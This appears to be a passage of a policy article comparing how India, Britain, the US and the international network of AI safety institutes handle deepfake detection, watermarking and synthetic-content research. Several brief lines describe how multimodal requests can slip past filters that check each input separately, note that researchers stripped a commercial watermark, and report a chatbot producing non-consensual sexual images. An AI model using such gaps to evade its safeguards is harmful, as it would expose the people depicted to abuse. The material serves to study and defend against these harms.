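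Vishleshak means "analyst". According to its full title, the detector should resist deliberate attempts to fool it, explain its results, and achieve "domain generalization", meaning that it should work on fakes unlike those in its training data. Published detectors that lack this ability did little better than guessing on circulating fakes. The state's forensic service is helping to build the tool and will probably use it. The service can supply real cases and report whether the tool helps with them. The project covers forged signatures as well as deepfakes, and a forensic laboratory has to examine both.

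IIT Kharagpur's detector is meant to catch cloned voices in real time, according to Biometric Update's *India highlights deepfake detection projects as social media rules take effect*. The team will face the usual problems of live calls in many languages, including short clips, compressed sound and the rarity of fakes. The team will need plenty of genuine speech as well as fakes in each language, or the detector may raise too many false alarms.

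The other two projects are not about detection or marking. Digital Futures Lab, a research group, and Karya, which produces training data for AI, are building free resources for measuring gender bias in language models for agriculture. A biased model might, for example, assume that every farmer is a man and give women advice about kitchen gardens when they asked about wheat. Anvil is a penetration-testing tool according to its full title, but it targets language models and other generative AI, so it is probably closer to automated red-teaming.

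These five projects and the eight earlier ones bring the total to 13, of which only three detect deepfakes. In July 2026 Jitin Prasada, a junior IT minister, told parliament about 13 responsible AI projects, but ETV Bharat's *Govt Strengthens Rules To Curb AI Deepfakes* (2026) reported them as 13 projects for deepfake detection. Biometric Update repeated the figure.

### Where the watermarking project went

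Watermarking was a theme of the second call, but none of the five projects chosen addresses it. In March 2026 New India Samachar reported that the government was evaluating further projects on watermarking and other subjects. The report may have described an earlier stage, because it still gave the total as eight projects, five months after the ministry had chosen five more. Shrivastava gave the total as 13 in October, which matches the eight plus the five, and no watermarking project seems to have been added.

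The government hasn't explained the gap. One plausible reason is that the company that runs a generator has to add the mark, and an Indian university can't put a watermark into ChatGPT's answers. But it could do other useful work on marking, such as measuring how many watermarks survive being sent through the messaging apps that Indians use, or developing a text watermark that remains after translation from Hindi to Bengali.

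India also funds generators of its own. In late 2026 the ministry presented three AI models that two companies in Bengaluru had built with the mission's support. The largest, EKA-1, handles more than 100 languages and can run on a customer's own computers without an internet connection. The government could make a watermark a condition of such funding. A customer could still remove the watermark from an offline copy, but the output of everyone who runs the model as supplied would carry it. India's labelling rules don't require this, because they exclude text on its own.

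None of the three detectors seems to be ready. Patrika describes Saakshya as still in development, and ETV Bharat's account of Prasada's statement mentions no released tool or test result. It may also be hard to tell how good the detectors are once they are released. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained in October that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark of its own. Without a shared Indian test, each team will probably report results on its own recordings, and a buyer won't be able to compare the three detectors with each other or with a commercial product. A hub could solve this without building a detector, by collecting genuine and fake recordings in each major language, keeping them secret, and running every team's software on them.

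The government has meanwhile gone straight from funding research to mandating tools. Since February 2026 its rules have required large platforms to use technical measures to check whether uploads are synthetic, although nobody in the IndiaAI programme has published a test of such measures. Further rules will take longer. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). By 6 December it hadn't appeared, and the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

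Training people may have done more against fraud so far than any detector. The government has held 6,650 cybersecurity workshops for more than 1.1 million people, including students, teachers and police. The mother in Nashik exposed the deepfake of her daughter by asking a question, which anyone can learn to do.

### British grants and a British test

The UK's institute has funded research through its Systemic AI Safety Grants, which support work to protect society and infrastructure from AI-related risks. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, more than 300 applicants competed, over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, and an expert panel assessed those before the institute picked 20. Each project can receive up to £200,000, so the total is at most £4 million, about 6% of the institute's annual spending.

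Two of the 20 projects concern misinformation. A team at the Alan Turing Institute is studying how AI-made disinformation could cause public disorder after events such as terrorist attacks. Researchers from Oxford, McGill University and the Canadian institute Mila are working on AI agents that help people judge whether information is reliable. Most of the others study AI in hospitals, courts, workplaces and similar settings. Judging by their titles, none of the 20 builds a deepfake detector or a watermark.

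In early 2026 the British government began working with Microsoft, academics and other experts on an evaluation framework, a common method for judging detection tools, according to Liberal.gr, a Greek news site. The tests will use realistic threats such as sexual abuse, fraud and impersonation. The results should show the government and the police where detection still fails, and the government plans to use them to tell industry what standard it expects. Setting that standard would bring Britain close to requiring detection, though it would be weaker than a law.

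Government testing could supply what detection research most lacks, a comparison of every product on the same hidden material. A government can also set different targets for different users, such as banks and the police.

Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, presented the framework for the government. Liberal.gr's report names no lead department and doesn't mention the AI Security Institute, which is part of her ministry. If the institute has a role in the framework, it is not a prominent one.

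The government justified the project with its own estimate that people shared about 8 million deepfakes in 2025, up from 500,000 in 2023. The estimate is necessarily rough, because nobody can count the fakes that fooled everyone who saw them, and the total depends on whether harmless face-swap jokes are included. Still, a change in counting method would not easily explain a sixteenfold rise.

### American guidance

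NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) is the most thorough guidance from any institute. The US institute released it in November 2024, on the day the international network first met. It covers detection and what NIST calls provenance data tracking, meaning watermarks and metadata.

NIST considers watermarks and metadata suitable for the general public because the results are fairly easy to understand. It considers content-based detection suitable for trained analysts, for example at a social media company, who can weigh a probability against other evidence. For elections, defence and investigations of abuse images, NIST recommends several layers of protection. It also suggests giving an image both a durable hidden watermark and signed metadata. The EU's Code of Practice calls for companies to use the same combination.

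NIST also warns that accurate information about a file can mislead people. Somebody might post a 2019 photograph of a flood and say that it shows today's flood. The camera's signature is valid and the picture is genuine, so a viewer who sees a "verified" badge may trust the false caption more. According to NIST, none of the techniques is a comprehensive solution on its own.

One chapter covers AI-generated sexual images of children and of adults who have not consented. Labels are of little use for these images, which harm the people in them even if everyone knows they are fake. NIST therefore discusses filtering training data, users' requests and the generator's output. It also describes red-teaming and matching files against a list of known abuse images.

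Parts of the guidance are out of date. NIST thought most of the techniques might be years away from widespread use on mobile devices. Google's Pixel 10 already signs its photographs, although most people still own phones that don't.

NIST has also tested detectors in its GenAI evaluations, which began in 2024. Some teams submit generators, and others submit detectors that try to tell the generators' output from human work. This lets both sides improve, and it avoids one weakness of a fixed collection of fakes, which goes out of date while detectors are still training on it.

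The US institute has since moved away from the subject. NIST wrote the report under an executive order that President Trump revoked two months after the report came out, and the government has renamed the institute twice. Its best-known work since has concerned hacking and dangerous chemistry. Guidance on a fast-moving technology needs regular updates, which a small institute with other priorities may not provide.

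### Money from Australia and South Korea

Governments and charities pledged more than $11 million for research on synthetic content when the network first met, according to NIST's fact sheet on the launch, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*.

| Funder | Pledge |
|---|---|
| USAID, the US aid agency | $3.8 million |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years |
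| Australia | $1.42 million a year |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI developers and charities | $1 million |
| Omidyar Network | $0.25 million |

The headline figure seems to include only one year of funding from each country, since the first-year amounts add up to $11.27 million. Including South Korea's full commitment would raise the total to about $16.7 million. But only part of USAID's share was for synthetic content, as it was meant for AI projects in developing countries generally. The US government closed USAID in 2025, so some of that money may never have reached researchers.

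South Korea made the largest pledge, which funds its AI safety institute to work on detecting, preventing and reducing the risks of synthetic content. Australia's money goes through its national science agency, CSIRO. Both pledges fund research, and neither commits the government to using the results.

Singapore and Japan have put more of their effort into testing models. Singapore's institute led the network's first joint test with the British and American institutes, and Japan's institute published the red-teaming manual for companies. The joint test covered general knowledge, multilingual ability and made-up answers in Meta's Llama 3.1, not deepfakes. But the testers' main finding, that small differences in method can change the results, also applies to detectors. If two countries tested the same detector and only one compressed the recordings first, they could easily reach opposite conclusions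 about whether to buy it.

### What the network agreed to study

Canada's main contribution is the research agenda on synthetic content, which it led with Australia and which the network published on 14 July 2025. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes set out four questions for researchers and the people who fund them:

1. How can developers test and improve the safeguards that stop models from producing harmful content?
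2. How can anyone evaluate the techniques for showing where content came from?
3. How does synthetic content spread, and how do the content and the techniques affect public trust?
4. What would make the techniques better?

Under the question about safeguards, the network points out that companies with large resources do much of the work on preventing sexual deepfakes, and asks for more independent research. It also warns that when a generator accepts both pictures and text, a harmless picture and a harmless sentence can combine into a harmful request, which a filter that checks each separately would miss. For example, a holiday photo of a colleague and an instruction to change somebody's clothes are each harmless alone but may be harmful together.

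The network found no systematic, realistic and standardised way to evaluate the techniques. Researchers therefore disagree about how well particular methods work, and a company can choose the test that makes its product look best. The network wants public benchmarks that resemble the content that actually circulates, cover several languages, and include attempts to remove or forge watermarks. However, it also warns that a watermark nobody can remove could let others track the person who made the content.

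The question about spread and trust includes effects that laboratory tests can't measure. For instance, labels may change how people judge unlabelled content, and it isn't known whether users understand the labels. Tools designed for rich countries could also widen existing gaps elsewhere. If cameras that sign photographs are expensive, a freelance reporter with a cheap phone might find it harder than a news agency to get a genuine picture believed.

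The network suggests developing text watermarks that survive translation and detectors that raise fewer false alarms about people writing in a second language. It also suggests using evidence from outside the file, such as how an account behaves and whom it cooperates with. This fits the argument that detection gets easier with many samples from one source. The network also recommends studying how people work with a detector's result, a subject it considers neglected.

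Its general finding, that no single technique reliably protects against unidentified synthetic content, matches what NIST concluded eight months earlier. The agenda is not binding, and each member decides for itself what to work on.

Nine of the network's ten founding members supported the agenda. The United States did not, although it had chaired the network and promoted an outline of the agenda in November 2024. It gave no public explanation and stayed in the network. The most likely reason it withheld support is the change of government in Washington. India isn't a member, although the agenda's questions about languages and poorer countries concern it more than they concern most of the signatories.

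### The network's new name

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the announcement by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, presents the change as a new focus on helping the science of evaluation keep up with the technology. Adam Beaumont, then interim director of the British institute, said it would help partners develop rigorous and practical ways of testing advanced AI.

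The announcement doesn't mention synthetic content, which had been one of three topics at the network's first meeting a year earlier. The new name could still cover the subject, because testing how well a watermark survives is a form of measurement, and the agenda's second question is about that. But "advanced AI" usually refers to the most capable models, which don't include a voice cloner that runs on a laptop.

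### Neglect or a division of labour

This shift can be read as neglect of the harm that AI already does. Most people are more likely to encounter a cloned voice or a fake nude picture than an AI-assisted attack on a research network. The British institute's money and staff go mainly to work on hacking, biological weapons and similar dangers, while its grants on misinformation are worth at most £400,000. *India's AI Safety Institute*, in Tech Policy Press, argues that India's institute should go beyond safety testing and standards and also advise policymakers and companies on risks that depend on a country's society, languages and culture, which tests of a model on its own can easily miss.

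The institutes may instead be leaving deepfakes to bodies better placed to deal with them. Regulators, unlike the institutes, can fine a platform or order it to remove a picture. Britain's communications and privacy regulators both opened investigations in early 2026 after Elon Musk's chatbot Grok produced sexual images of people, including children, without their consent. The EU's marking duties and India's labelling rules also come from authorities with legal powers.

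Access is another argument for dividing the work. Few bodies outside the companies can get an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off, and the British institute is one of them. Fakes that circulate online are available to everyone, and university teams have tested dozens of deepfake detectors and even removed Google's watermark from pictures without special permission. An institute with a limited budget therefore adds more by testing unreleased models.

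Universities can't settle every question a regulator has, such as whether a company's watermark is robust enough for EU law. A university team usually publishes one test and moves on, and companies test their own products. Someone has to maintain the tests, keep the test material secret and rerun the tests as generators change. The institutes already do similar work with models, and they need no legal powers to do this.

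The division is therefore reasonable where another public body takes on that job. Britain has begun to do so with its evaluation framework, though the framework will be much less useful if the results stay private. In the EU, the AI Office has technical staff and enforcement powers. The division is harder to justify in the United States, where NIST has the experience but the institute has turned to other work. It is hardest to justify in India, where platforms already have to check uploads but the institute that should validate the technology has yet to formally start.
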